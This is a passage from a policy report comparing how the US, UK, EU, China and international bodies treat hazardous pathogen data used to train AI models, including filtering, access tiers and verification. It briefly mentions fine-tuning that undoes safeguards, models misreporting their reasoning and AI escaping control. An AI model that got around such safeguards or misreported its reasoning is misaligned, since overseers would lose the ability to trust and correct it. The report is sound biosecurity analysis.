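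None of this restricts what data anyone may train AI on. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants governments to use AI for biodefense, and the lab fits that approach better than the proposal in *Science* to control data. But the lab will probably need sensitive pathogen data, and will then have to decide who may use them and whether to publish the models it trains on them. The government could set conditions on both decisions in return for its £100 million. Such funding conditions, the fourth stage, would test access controls on a small scale before anyone tried to impose them on all of British biology.

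The lab would be in an awkward position to advise the government on broader rules, since those rules would bind the two companies providing up to two thirds of its resources. The government plans a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and the voluntary sector, but had not named them when it announced the lab.

Neither the institute's studies nor the plans for the lab specify which pathogen data a British university, database or company should withhold. The government's 2024 guidance on synthetic DNA covers orders for genetic material, not data.

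### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law, the fifth stage. It requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission gave "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" as an example of systemic risk in a press release quoted by ASIS International, a professional association for security managers.

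The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's request and published in July 2025. The code is optional, so it counts as guidance, the third stage. A developer may instead show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements, but one that does neither risks breaking the law. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

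#### What a developer must do about biology

According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, signatories must always examine four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that users might get around.

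Suppose a company plans to publish the parameters of a new model, but its tests show that the model helps novices with virology more than the company's own limit allows. Under the code, the company must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again.

The code lists eight examples of safeguards, and the first is "filtering and cleaning training data". The others include monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse, vetting users and keeping the parameters private at first. Filtering is optional, so a developer can comply without removing any biology. It does not seem to have been included with biology in mind, since the code's only example of data to filter is text that might teach a model to misreport its own reasoning.

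Other parts of the code make filtering more attractive for open-weight models. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including attempts to undo them by fine-tuning, and must suit how the developer releases the model. Filtering is one of the few safeguards on the list that would keep working for a while after people download the model.

Filtering might not work for long enough. An official at the AI Office could reasonably question whether a filter that costs less than 100 dollars to reverse is "sufficiently robust". If it isn't, the alternative under the code is probably to keep the parameters private, which would hurt a company whose business depends on open models much more than filtering would. Nobody has published a decision on this, and the answer may depend on how hard the filtered-out data are to find.

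The code also favours narrow restrictions. Its signatories agree that it should encourage safeguards that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and they accept that this precision takes more work. A filter that removed all of virology would be hard to reconcile with this. Signatories also agree that they will often have to match the state of the art unless a simpler method conclusively rules out the risk. If most leading developers began to filter hazardous biology, a company that did not would have to do more to justify its decision, even with no change to the code's text.

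#### What regulators and the public learn

The code gives the AI Office some information about training data that outsiders seldom get. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the office a report that describes its training data at a high level and lists all its safety measures and the limitations of each. A company that filters biology data should disclose this in the report and note that search tools can supply what the filter removed. The report must also include the company's test results and at least five random examples from each relevant test. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months unless little has changed.

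However, a "high-level" description could mention scientific data without revealing that the company had trained its model on millions of protein sequences, which Tu concluded Anthropic had done with Claude. The AI Office could ask for more detail, but only if someone there thought to ask. The drafters worried about this, writing that the office's staff were excellent but always facing urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of following frontier developments and working out what they meant for regulation. The reports also go to the office under confidentiality rules, so biologists elsewhere may never see them.

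The public gets less information. The AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. GPAI Safeguards, an unsigned website about the Act, describes the required level of detail as sufficient for compliance with copyright law. Such a summary could help novelists discover whether a company used their books without listing the viral genomes the company removed. It could still help researchers decide which models to test if it named the main scientific databases.

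#### Models the law leaves out

The EU's rules mainly address the worry that a general-purpose model will help a novice. They do much less about specialised tools that could help an expert design something new. The larger Evo 2 model is well below the computing threshold, and it probably would not count as general-purpose either, because the Act reserves that term for models that can do many kinds of task. The rules would cover a model like Claude Fable 5.2, which is general-purpose but also predicts proteins well, but not a dedicated protein model with the same ability.

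This gap is unlikely to close by itself. The drafters wrote the code for perhaps 5 to 15 companies. They expected the number of models above the computing threshold to grow into the hundreds within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or base it partly on capabilities. Raising it would move biological models even further outside the law. Basing it partly on capabilities could bring some of them in, but only if legislators also extended the rules beyond general-purpose models.

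The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, includes rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. These rules would make it harder to turn a dangerous design into an organism, but would not limit what an AI model can learn.

### China

China has the most explicit official text on the subject. In September 2024 TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*. The framework tells developers to choose training data strictly and leave out "sensitive data in high-risk fields", among which it counts missiles and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

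The committee's reason resembles the Western concern about novices. It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use such weapons. It also recommends tracing how people use AI systems and registering systems whose computing and reasoning abilities pass a certain threshold. Excluding data is thus one safeguard among several, as in most American proposals.

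The instruction is a single sentence that gives developers little guidance and does not define "sensitive data". A company could read it narrowly, remove manuals on biological weapons, and still train on every viral genome in GenBank. A broader reading would require the company to remove much of virology, including what vaccine researchers need. The narrow reading seems more natural, because the sentence refers to weapons and not to pathogens. But it would miss the functional data that worry Bloomfield and colleagues most, since those data come from ordinary research and have no obvious connection to weapons.

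#### The revised frameworks

The committee and the country's computer emergency response centre published a second version on 15 September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, shows that this version kept the instruction to exclude weapons data. It also explained the problem in more detail. It warned that developers often train models on broad datasets that may include basic knowledge relevant to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems can also look information up, according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025).

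Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models inevitably take in dual-use knowledge during training. But if hazardous knowledge is spread through ordinary scientific text, removing documents about weapons will leave much of it behind. Removing them also wouldn't stop a model from looking up what it lacks.

The second version also warned that open-source models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". In response, it proposed only assessing more carefully how flaws in such models spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Excluding weapons data would do more good here. Chinese companies publish many of the world's leading open-weight models, so if they filtered their data well, the rest of the world would benefit too.

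The current version dates from 14 September 2026. The official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), describes updated risk categories and adjusted remedies. The state broadcaster's summary, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), adds that the framework now covers the whole process from data to supply chains and matches the strictness of each measure to the level of risk. Neither account mentions weapons data, so they don't show whether the committee kept the instruction. It would be surprising if the committee had dropped it, since the previous revision kept it and concern about weapons has grown since then.

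The instruction seems hard to enforce. In the broadcaster's report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data. A government that cannot yet routinely check data for tampering would probably also struggle to check whether a company had removed the right biological data.

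#### The force of the frameworks

These frameworks are guidance, the third stage, rather than law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first to a toolbox for preparing more detailed rules. But they carry more weight than most guidance, because the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI developers, oversaw their drafting, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the second version.

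China also tends to turn such documents into standards quickly. Four months after the first framework, the committee published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after the second framework, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to make such guidance binding much faster than the United States would. But they note that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far.

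#### A filtering standard aimed at something else

The standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 illustrates this priority. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) requires companies to filter all training data before use. It contains the procedures that a rule on biological data would need, including inspection methods and pass marks, but applies them to other material.

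Companies have to remove "illegal and unhealthy information", which the standard defines mainly by listing 29 kinds of risk. The list begins with subverting state power and also covers discrimination, copyright infringement and privacy violations. It has no category for weapons or biology. The closest entries are promoting terrorism, endangering national security and anything else that Chinese law prohibits. An inspector might apply one of these to instructions for making a weapon, but would be unlikely to apply one to a table of measurements from a respectable virology laboratory.

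Adding hazardous biology to the list would not be enough, because the pass marks are far too lenient for it. Inspectors check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be free of listed content. They also use automated tools to check at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent. These limits may make sense for content that is common and does limited harm in small amounts, but hazardous biology is rare. If 1,000 documents in a collection of one million were hazardous and the rest were harmless, the unfiltered collection would be 99.9 percent clean and would probably pass both checks. A rule for biology would need a different measure, such as the share of hazardous documents that a filter catches.

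The standard's legal force is also limited. It is designated GB/T, which means it is a recommended national standard, although according to its introduction it supports the official registration and testing of AI services. It is aimed primarily at services that can influence public opinion, so it would not obviously cover a biological model that a university published for other scientists. Its American translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), question how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei all helped draft the standard, so they at least know what it requires.

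A companion standard deals specifically with training and fine-tuning data. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft, describes the draft's concerns as people's physical safety, disinformation and criticism of the Communist Party. China issued the final standard in April 2025, but CSET had seen no public copy of the full text when it published the translation, so the standard does little to reassure other governments.

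#### Would new legislation change this?

China is preparing broader AI legislation, which could make the exclusion of weapons data binding. In March 2026 the head of the national legislature's standing committee said it would step up research on AI laws, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). In May the State Council, China's cabinet, promised in its work plan for the year to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", according to a partial translation in National Law Review.

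The plan includes legislation on data, which may have little to do with weapons. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) lists data alongside computing power, algorithms and supply-chain security, and separately mentions property rights in data. The law could therefore be mostly about who owns data and how companies can get more of it, much like several bills before the US Congress.

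In November 2026 Chinese officials said they were also preparing safety standards that would apply from a system's development to its use. Development includes training, so the standards would be an obvious place for a rule on hazardous biology. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that the proposals partly address the fear of AI escaping human control and that officials gave no timetable.

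A binding rule would most likely come from a new law requiring companies to meet official standards, one of which would repeat the framework's sentence on weapons data. China could do this without much new drafting. But someone would still have to decide which biological data count as sensitive, and China's published documents define this no more clearly than America's. If the rule left the term undefined, cautious companies might remove far too much biological data and others almost none.

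### International bodies

Models and datasets cross borders easily, so one country's restrictions achieve less if others do not adopt them. International bodies have discussed AI and biology for several years but have done little about training data.

The document that comes closest is INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which is unofficial but appears on a website of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. It grew out of talks between American, Chinese and other experts. INHR, which has branches in the United States and Geneva, runs the talks with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A working group on AI and biology met in Thailand and the United States, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and at a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva. Its members took part as individuals, and the text does not necessarily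 reflect all of their views.

One of its twenty recommendations is that governments consider when they should regulate open-source models with capabilities of concern, possibly by limiting access to the models' code, parameters and training data, so that safeguards are harder to remove. Such limits would not keep hazardous data out of training, since a developer could train on everything and publish nothing. However, the recommendation also suggests considering limits on open access to the parameters of models trained on "high volumes of sensitive biological data", which would cover models that approved users of restricted data wanted to publish.

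The text also recommends that governments assess the risks of biological models before developers build them, which would be early enough to affect the choice of data, and that they treat general-purpose and biological models separately. It is much firmer on screening DNA orders, where it calls for policies, than on data, where governments need only "consider" and "analyze" the options.

The list of supporters is more remarkable than the recommendations. It includes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where Pannu works, along with Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University and an Indian military think tank. Institutions from rival countries evidently agree that access to some models and data may need limits. But their governments have not agreed to anything, and such cautious wording would have been easy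 to accept.

#### The Biological Weapons Convention and the WHO

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors and doesn't specifically regulate datasets or AI models. It also commits its members to sharing scientific information for peaceful purposes, so a country restricting pathogen data would have to explain how the restriction complies with the treaty.

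A treaty that works by consensus adapts slowly to new technology. INHR asks governments to consider creating a process to give the convention's members scientific advice on AI and other emerging technologies. This could help countries agree on which capabilities are dangerous before they argue about which data to restrict. The process would be part of the first stage, hearing evidence, as are the discussions experts have held alongside the convention's meetings.

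The World Health Organization (WHO) already includes data in its definition of biosecurity, which INHR borrows from the WHO's global guidance framework for responsible use of the life sciences. The framework defines biosecurity as protecting and controlling biological agents, "data or equipment", biotechnologies, and skills and information about how to handle them, to prevent theft, misuse or release. A health ministry could therefore present controls on access to functional data as part of ordinary biosecurity rather than a new kind of censorship. However, the definition does not specify which data to control, and WHO guidance is not binding.

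The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, collects scientific evidence for governments and leaves the choice of policy to them. China has meanwhile promoted its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its legislators ratified an agreement to establish the organisation on 6 November 2026, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). If the organisation takes up safety standards, China could propose its sentence on weapons data as an international standard.

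### How the measures compare

The table shows how far each measure has gone on the five-stage scale. A binding law's provision on training data may be optional, so where this matters, the last column specifies what the stage applies to.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Provision on training data | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy on high-risk life-science research (2026) | None; exempts most computational research | 4, for laboratory experiments |
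| United States | NIH notice on human genomic data (2025) | Limits sharing of generative models trained on controlled-access genomes, to protect privacy | 4 |
| United States | Web of Biological Data Act | Tiered safeguards against "misuse", which the bill does not define | Proposed law |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute's filtering studies (2025 and 2026) | Evidence on what filtering does, without instructions to developers | 2 |
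| United Kingdom | AI Biosecurity Lab (2026) | None in the founding announcement | None on data; funds defensive research |
| European Union | AI Act | Developers must publish a summary of training data; no duty to exclude any biology | 5, for reducing systemic risk and publishing the summary |
| European Union | Code of practice (2025) | Filtering is one of eight examples of safeguards | 3 |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 and 2.0 (2024 and 2025) | Exclude sensitive data on biological and other weapons | 3 |
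| China | Standard GB/T 45654 (2025) | Filter all data for 29 kinds of content, none specific to weapons or biology | 3, with a role in official registration |
| China | Planned AI legislation | Would cover data in general | Proposed law |
| International | INHR's recommendations (2025) | Consider limiting access to the training data and parameters of some models | None; advice from outside government |
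| International | WHO guidance on the life sciences | Definition of biosecurity includes data and information; no rule on AI training | 3 |

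## Which data should be covered, and who should decide?

The official texts that come closest to restricting biological data do not define their most important terms. China's guidance does not define "sensitive data", and the Web of Biological Data Act does not define "misuse". A definition could name dangerous pathogens or describe dangerous abilities. Either way, someone would have to apply it to particular datasets, and check who uses them and whether developers had complied.

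### Lists of pathogens and tests of capability

Governments have traditionally regulated dangerous biology by listing agents. A list is easy to follow because a laboratory can tell whether it applies. But officials wrote the existing lists to control organisms. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, notes that the Federal Select Agent Program governs who may possess an agent, not who may see its genetic sequence. Many of those sequences are in GenBank, a public database.

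The idea of using a list of pathogens to decide which data to restrict is more than twenty years old. The National Research Council's *Seeking Security* (2004) describes an October 2003 workshop on access to pathogen genomes. The study's sponsors had suggested withholding the genomes of listed bioterrorism agents and publishing the rest. None of the participants supported this. Most of the listed genomes were already public, scientists needed them to develop treatments, and a terrorist could choose a pathogen that was not on the list. Findings about one species could also apply to another. Researchers had applied findings about a common soil bacterium directly to its close relative, the bacterium that causes anthrax.

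In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and others instead recommend testing AI models for capabilities of concern, whatever the pathogen. Biotechnologists increasingly use parts of one organism to give another new traits, so the danger is not limited to named species. A list can also give officials a false sense of security. The group would still keep lists for controlling whole organisms. Because nobody can test a model for every conceivable misuse, they would start with capabilities that could lead to pandemics in people, or to similar outbreaks in animals, plants or the environment.

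The draft Biosecurity Data Levels apply similar thinking to data. Four cases show how the results differ from those of a list.

| Dataset | Under a list of dangerous agents | Under the draft data levels |
|---|---|---|
| Immune evasion by a newly discovered virus, from a family that infects people | Open until someone lists the virus | Restricted |
| The published genome of a listed bacterium | Restricted | Open |
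| Potency of variants of a listed toxin | Restricted | Open |
| Immune evasion by a virus used in gene therapy | Open | Probably restricted |

The list does badly on the first two, because it leaves out a new virus until officials add it and restricts a genome that anyone can already download. It does better on toxins, which the draft levels omit because they name only data about viruses. Pannu, Bloomfield and their co-authors argue for putting pandemics first because a toxin can harm many people but cannot spread from one to another. They acknowledge that traditional biosafety pays more attention to smaller, more common risks. But several experts who submitted scenarios to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues described criminals training protein models on toxicology data to design toxins that existing screening would miss. Starting with pandemics is a sensible use of limited effort, but a government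 that did so could not claim to have dealt with biological weapons in general.

For gene therapy, the draft levels cover too much. The virus that gene therapists use most is not known to cause disease, but it belongs to the same family as one that does. The draft covers immune evasion in whole virus families, so it could put work on better treatments under the same controls as work on dangerous viruses.

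Capabilities are also hard to measure. To confirm that a model can design a more transmissible virus, someone would have to make the virus and test it, which could cause the accident the policy is meant to prevent. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which would measure a similar ability on something safer.

Anyone writing a rule on training data has to predict, before a model is trained, which data would give it a dangerous capability. The National Academies doubt that this can be done with any precision. "Risky data are hard to define", *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues, because researchers struggle to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. They cannot identify in advance which records to remove so that a model can't predict increased virulence but can still predict that a virus used in a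 vaccine is harmless. The main option would be to exclude "large swaths" of data, which the Academies consider impractical and more likely to hinder research.

Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict whole types of data, so they do not need to pick out individual records. The AI Security Institute's later experiment partly supports this approach. Removing all viral proteins, less than 1 percent of the sequences, barely affected predictions about other proteins, so an exclusion need not cover much of biology. But the Academies' example concerned separating harmful virology from helpful virology, which no experiment has shown a filter can do. Access controls answer this objection better than filtering does, because an approved vaccine developer could still train on the restricted data.

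A workable rule will probably combine a list with a capability test. Bloomfield and colleagues would have their proposed Pathogen Data Board specify virus families, traits and quantities of data, so most scientists would check a list instead of judging capabilities themselves. Listing families is better than listing species because a newly discovered virus often belongs to a known family. Limiting the rule to a few traits would leave most research on those families open, and named exemptions could deal with cases like gene therapy. The Board would add or remove items based on capabilities of concern.

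### One rule for two kinds of model?

Suppose a journal publishes an article on how variants of a virus evade immunity. The text explains the methods and findings, and an accompanying file holds thousands of measurements. A general-purpose model could learn from the text and help a novice understand it, while a biological model would learn from the file. The draft levels would restrict the file but not the text, because no restricted level mentions articles, manuals or textbooks.

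In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Pannu described refusals and classifiers as the way companies keep chatbots from sharing dangerous knowledge. The data levels are for biological models, which academics customarily publish for others to modify. Pannu thinks it would be very hard to secure the models themselves, and hopes that controlling a little of the data would let scientists keep sharing the models.

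Extending the levels to text would be a mistake. Textbook virology is in many libraries and websites, medical students need it, and no host could control access to it. A government that wanted to limit what chatbots learn about weapons would do better to place a duty on their developers and test the finished models. Biological models would need separate tests, because a language model can answer written questions, whereas Evo 2's developers had to adapt an existing set of computational tasks on the effects of mutations to test it.

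Regulators cannot sort developers as neatly as they can sort data, though. Tu's results suggest that Anthropic trained Claude on large numbers of protein sequences, so a general-purpose model may learn from both articles and data files. A rule on functional data should therefore apply to anyone who wants the data, whatever kind of model they plan to train.

### Existing and new data

For viral sequences, a rule limited to new data would achieve little, because so much is already public. It could achieve more for functional data. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the Academies' study, notes that well-curated datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. According to the National Research Council, participants in the 2003 workshop thought that databases of functional results, then just starting, were unlikely to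 help terrorists at the time but might later.

The value of controlling new data falls with every year of delay. Suppose public databases hold 1,000 measurements of some trait in a virus family, and a new automated laboratory will produce 50,000 more each year. If a rule restricting new data takes effect before the laboratory opens, only about 2 percent of the measurements will be public a year later. If it takes effect two years after the laboratory opens, 101,000 measurements will already be public. The rule will then protect only later measurements, which may add little to what a model can learn. How much the rule achieves therefore also depends on how much better the new data are than the old.

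The balance could also shift for reasons that no rule controls. Restricting measurements will matter less if models learn to predict traits well from sequences alone, or if experiments become so cheap that many laboratories can repeat them. Any data that governments release during an outbreak will also stay public after it ends.

Such a rule also needs a definition of "new". Bloomfield and colleagues include protein structures that software predicts from viral sequences in BDL-1. If someone runs public software on a public genome, the predicted structure is new, but anyone else can reproduce it, so restricting it would be pointless. The case is harder when a researcher uses an AI agent to gather measurements from hundreds of old papers into one consistent table. None of the measurements is new, but the table may be the first version fit for training a model. The proposal's phrase "newly created"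 data could be read to include or exclude this table.

A reasonable test is whether a competent person could quickly reproduce the dataset from public sources. Under this test, the predicted structure would stay open, while the table might deserve protection. As AI agents get better at this work, fewer compilations will be hard to reproduce, so controls on them will protect less.

### Harmless records that become sensitive together

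The table of old measurements illustrates a wider problem. Judd warns that records that carry little risk separately can together let someone reconstruct a pathogen's characteristics. Merging federal databases makes this easier and gives attackers a single target.

Suppose a hospital publishes an anonymized table of how ill its patients became, labelled by sample number, and a public database holds the genome of the virus from each sample under the same number. The hospital's table would probably be BDL-0 and the genomes BDL-1. A reviewer who looked at either dataset alone would have no reason to object, but combining them would link genetic sequences to disease severity, which is the kind of information that BDL-3 is meant to protect.

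Judd proposes monitoring users for suspicious patterns of access, as do Bloomfield and colleagues, who specifically mention unusual combinations of datasets. Monitoring could work inside a controlled platform, although they admit that nobody yet knows what normal use looks like, so false alarms are likely. It would not work for open data, which people can download anonymously and combine at home. In the hospital example, restricting the sample numbers that connect the two datasets would be simpler. Researchers could then use either dataset freely and would need approval only to join them.

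Officials could easily go too far, because a rule against every combination of data that might reveal something dangerous would cover much of biology. The National Research Council notes that human genes help explain how pathogens cause disease, and that scientists learn about one microbe by comparing it with many others. On The Cognitive Revolution, Pannu suggests two useful limits, though for AI capabilities in general: how directly a capability leads to harm, and how severe the harm would be. Under those limits, a combination that becomes dangerous only with several more models and expert judgement would stay open.

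### Who classifies the data and who checks users?

Bloomfield and colleagues would have the scientist decide first, a local committee review the decision, and a new independent board set the rules. Judd would use existing agencies instead. NIST would develop standard descriptions for biological data, including a risk tier, and software would assign them as laboratories generated data, where feasible. A committee under OSTP, the White House science office, would write a single agreement specifying who may use each tier.

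Judd's plan could start sooner, and automatic labelling would treat similar datasets alike. But the plan is designed for federal data, so it would leave out private laboratories, and the software would be less reliable on experiments unlike those it was set up to recognise. An independent board could cover everyone and judge the hard cases, but it would need information that outside scientists lack. Pannu notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's AI testing unit, has access to intelligence that developers do not have. The unit should therefore advise any board, even if it does not make the decisions.

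There is a similar conflict over who should approve users. Only federal employees sat on the committee that controlled the NIH's main archive of human genetic data. According to the National Academies, researchers disliked this because it excluded universities from the decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues share some of the complaints about the NIH's committees, but they also distrust scientists as judges of their own field's risks. A panel of both officials and scientists, with fixed deadlines and a right of appeal, would address both concerns better than either group deciding alone.

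The NIH committee also reviewed every request separately, even from people who had applied before. The All of Us health database, which approves people instead of projects, had contracts with 1,038 institutions by December 2024, so its method works on a large scale. The Academies doubt that it would suit AI training data, because users cannot take the models they train out of the system. That criticism is fair for ordinary biological data, but Bloomfield and colleagues want this restriction for the most hazardous data, which makes All of Us a better precedent than the Academies suggest.

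Approving each person once seems adequate for the lower levels, where the main aim is to end anonymous access. At the top levels, a trusted person's project may still be a bad idea, so reviewing each project is worth the delay. Judd would let researchers use one set of credentials across all federal databases, since someone studying microbes may now have to deal with ten or more. That would save a lot of time, but a stolen credential would also give a thief access to more databases.

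### How could a regulator verify training data?

A regulator could ask developers which data they used, but a false or vague answer would be hard to detect. Better records would help, and the National Academies recommend tracking where biological data come from and linking each AI tool to the data behind it. They want this mainly to protect data from errors and tampering, but an inspector could use the same records to trace restricted data into a model.

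Testing a model gives only partial evidence of whether it was trained on restricted data. A model that predicts restricted measurements unusually well has probably learned from them or from similar data. A poor score proves little, because a model can do badly on viruses that were in its training data, as ESM-2 does. A company could also release a model that passes the test and then train it further.

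The most reliable evidence would come from the database. If a dataset exists only inside a trusted research environment, the host can record who used it and what code they ran. Bloomfield and colleagues propose cryptographic signatures to stop anyone from altering these logs. The regulator would then need to examine only the developers who had access, not every company that trains a model. The regulator might also adapt the decoy records that the proposers suggest for catching intruders. If a model could complete a decoy that appeared nowhere else, its developer very likely trained it on the restricted dataset. The decoys would need careful design to avoid misleading legitimate researchers.

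All of this assumes that the regulator knows the dataset exists. Pannu, when asked on The Cognitive Revolution, knew of no system that could search the internet for stray hazardous data the way wastewater monitoring searches for pathogens. For now, regulators depend on scientists to report such data themselves. Private laboratories are the biggest gap because they have no duty to deposit their data in national databases. A binding rule would need to require them to register certain projects before starting and penalize them if they don't.

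Verifying compliance is much more practical for new, restricted data than for old, public data. Anyone can download viral genomes from GenBank without leaving a useful record, so enforcing a ban on training with them would require inspecting the developer's own files.

### The risk of publishing a list

A clear rule about what honest scientists should protect also reveals to everyone else what is worth stealing. According to *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, some AI companies have kept the content of their biosecurity tests secret for this reason. Pannu, Bloomfield and their co-authors suggest a secure system for developers to share the tests with one another and with governments.

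The rules themselves would have to be public. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that any laboratory can apply, and scientists cannot comply with a rule or appeal against it without seeing it. Publishing broad categories reveals little, because American policy on laboratory research already names traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion as causes for concern.

A catalogue of particular datasets would be much more useful to an attacker. Judd would attach a biosecurity risk label to each dataset in the federal system, which would help hosts apply the right controls. But if the labels were public, anyone could search for the highest-risk data. This might only show thieves where to look if the data were restricted, but it would lead people straight to files they could download if the data were open. This is another good reason to leave old data alone, because officials would not have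 to publish which public files they judge most dangerous.

The best compromise is to publish the categories and keep the index of datasets inside the controlled system. Approved researchers could search the index, and an independent reviewer could check that officials were not using secrecy to restrict more than the rules allow. Scientists would still learn why their data were restricted.

### Data and developers abroad

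In 2004 the National Research Council pointed out that the three largest genome databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, routinely shared their data. If the American one restricted a sequence, a user could go to another site. Withholding data might also make other countries suspect weapons research, a risk federal agencies considered when they had to decide whether to publish new smallpox sequences.

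The proposers reply that most data in the higher levels come from the United States, a point Bloomfield and Pannu discussed with Rozenshtein and colleagues. This argument is stronger for functional data, which expert laboratories have to produce, than for sequences. But Pannu also concedes that nobody keeps a comprehensive count of such datasets, so the claim is hard to check. The American share may also fall. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that the China National GeneBank provides infrastructure for government-directed biological AI, and that the United States has no equivalent. The Chinese company BioMap has built a protein model with 100 billion parameters, and ByteDance has released a competitor to AlphaFold 3.

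An American access rule would not bind developers abroad who have their own data. Pannu thinks this matters less than it seems, because a government has little use for a pandemic virus that would also infect its own people. On this view, China has as much reason as the United States to keep the data from terrorists and lone attackers, and a Chinese laboratory that guards its own data is not a problem. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues warn, however, that AI could make biological weapons easier to control and target, and therefore more attractive to states. Pannu's argument is convincing for today's pandemic viruses, but a policy should not depend on it indefinitely.

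Governments have some influence over foreign developers. They can refuse access to restricted data unless users agree not to publish models trained on it, although enforcing that agreement abroad would be difficult. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also suggest making federal contracts, grants and cloud computing credits conditional on basic biosecurity standards. Those conditions could influence only foreign companies that want American business.

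Governments would have to agree on common rules for everyone else. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that work could otherwise move to wherever the rules are weakest. A narrow rule should be easier to negotiate because Pannu expects its strictest levels to affect few laboratories. Wellcome, a British research charity, notes that governments are already discussing genomic data through the Convention on Biological Diversity and the World Health Organization. Those talks concern access to the data and sharing its benefits, so any agreement to restrict pathogen data would have to be compatible with what countries promise each other there.

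## What would restrictions cost science and free expression?

Checking who may use data slows down people with good reasons to use it. Bloomfield and colleagues, who propose such controls, accept this and write that governments "should be wary of imposing barriers to data access", partly because free expression matters. Their main reply to critics is that the controls would cover very little of biology, and that "responsible governance and scientific progress are not contradictions", as Axios quotes them. That is probably right for most biologists, but the few datasets they would restrict are also the ones that vaccine developers and outbreak investigators most want.

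### The first months of COVID-19

The University of Virginia commentary *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* applies the Biosecurity Data Levels to the start of the pandemic. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying the structure of the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, and how it binds to ACE2, a protein on the surface of human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic in March.

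According to the commentary, much of the functional research would probably have fallen under BDL-3 or even BDL-4. The draft definitions also seem to cover the genome itself, because BDL-1 includes new sequences from any virus that infects eukaryotes. The table applies the draft definitions to four kinds of data.

| Data on the new virus | Likely level | What an outside scientist would have needed |
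|---|---|---|
| The first genome | BDL-1 | An account, and a check that they were a legitimate researcher |
| Structures of the spike protein | BDL-1 | The same |
| How strongly different versions of the spike bind to ACE2 | BDL-3 | Proof of identity, approval of the particular use, and work inside a trusted research environment |
| Which mutations help the virus evade antibodies better than the original strain | BDL-4 | All of that, plus pre-screening |

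The lower controls might have delayed work by only hours, but even hours mattered in January 2020. Moderna finalized the sequence of its vaccine on 13 January, three days after the coronavirus genome appeared. The upper controls would have hindered later work more, such as choosing antibody treatments and predicting which variants would escape them. An American rule alone would not have held back the genome, because it came from scientists in China, but the international rules that the proposers want might have.

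#### What the emergency exception leaves open

Bloomfield and colleagues want policymakers to lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". The *Science* article proposes that expert panels provide for such exceptions. Neither document names an official who could lift restrictions overnight or sets a deadline for doing so.

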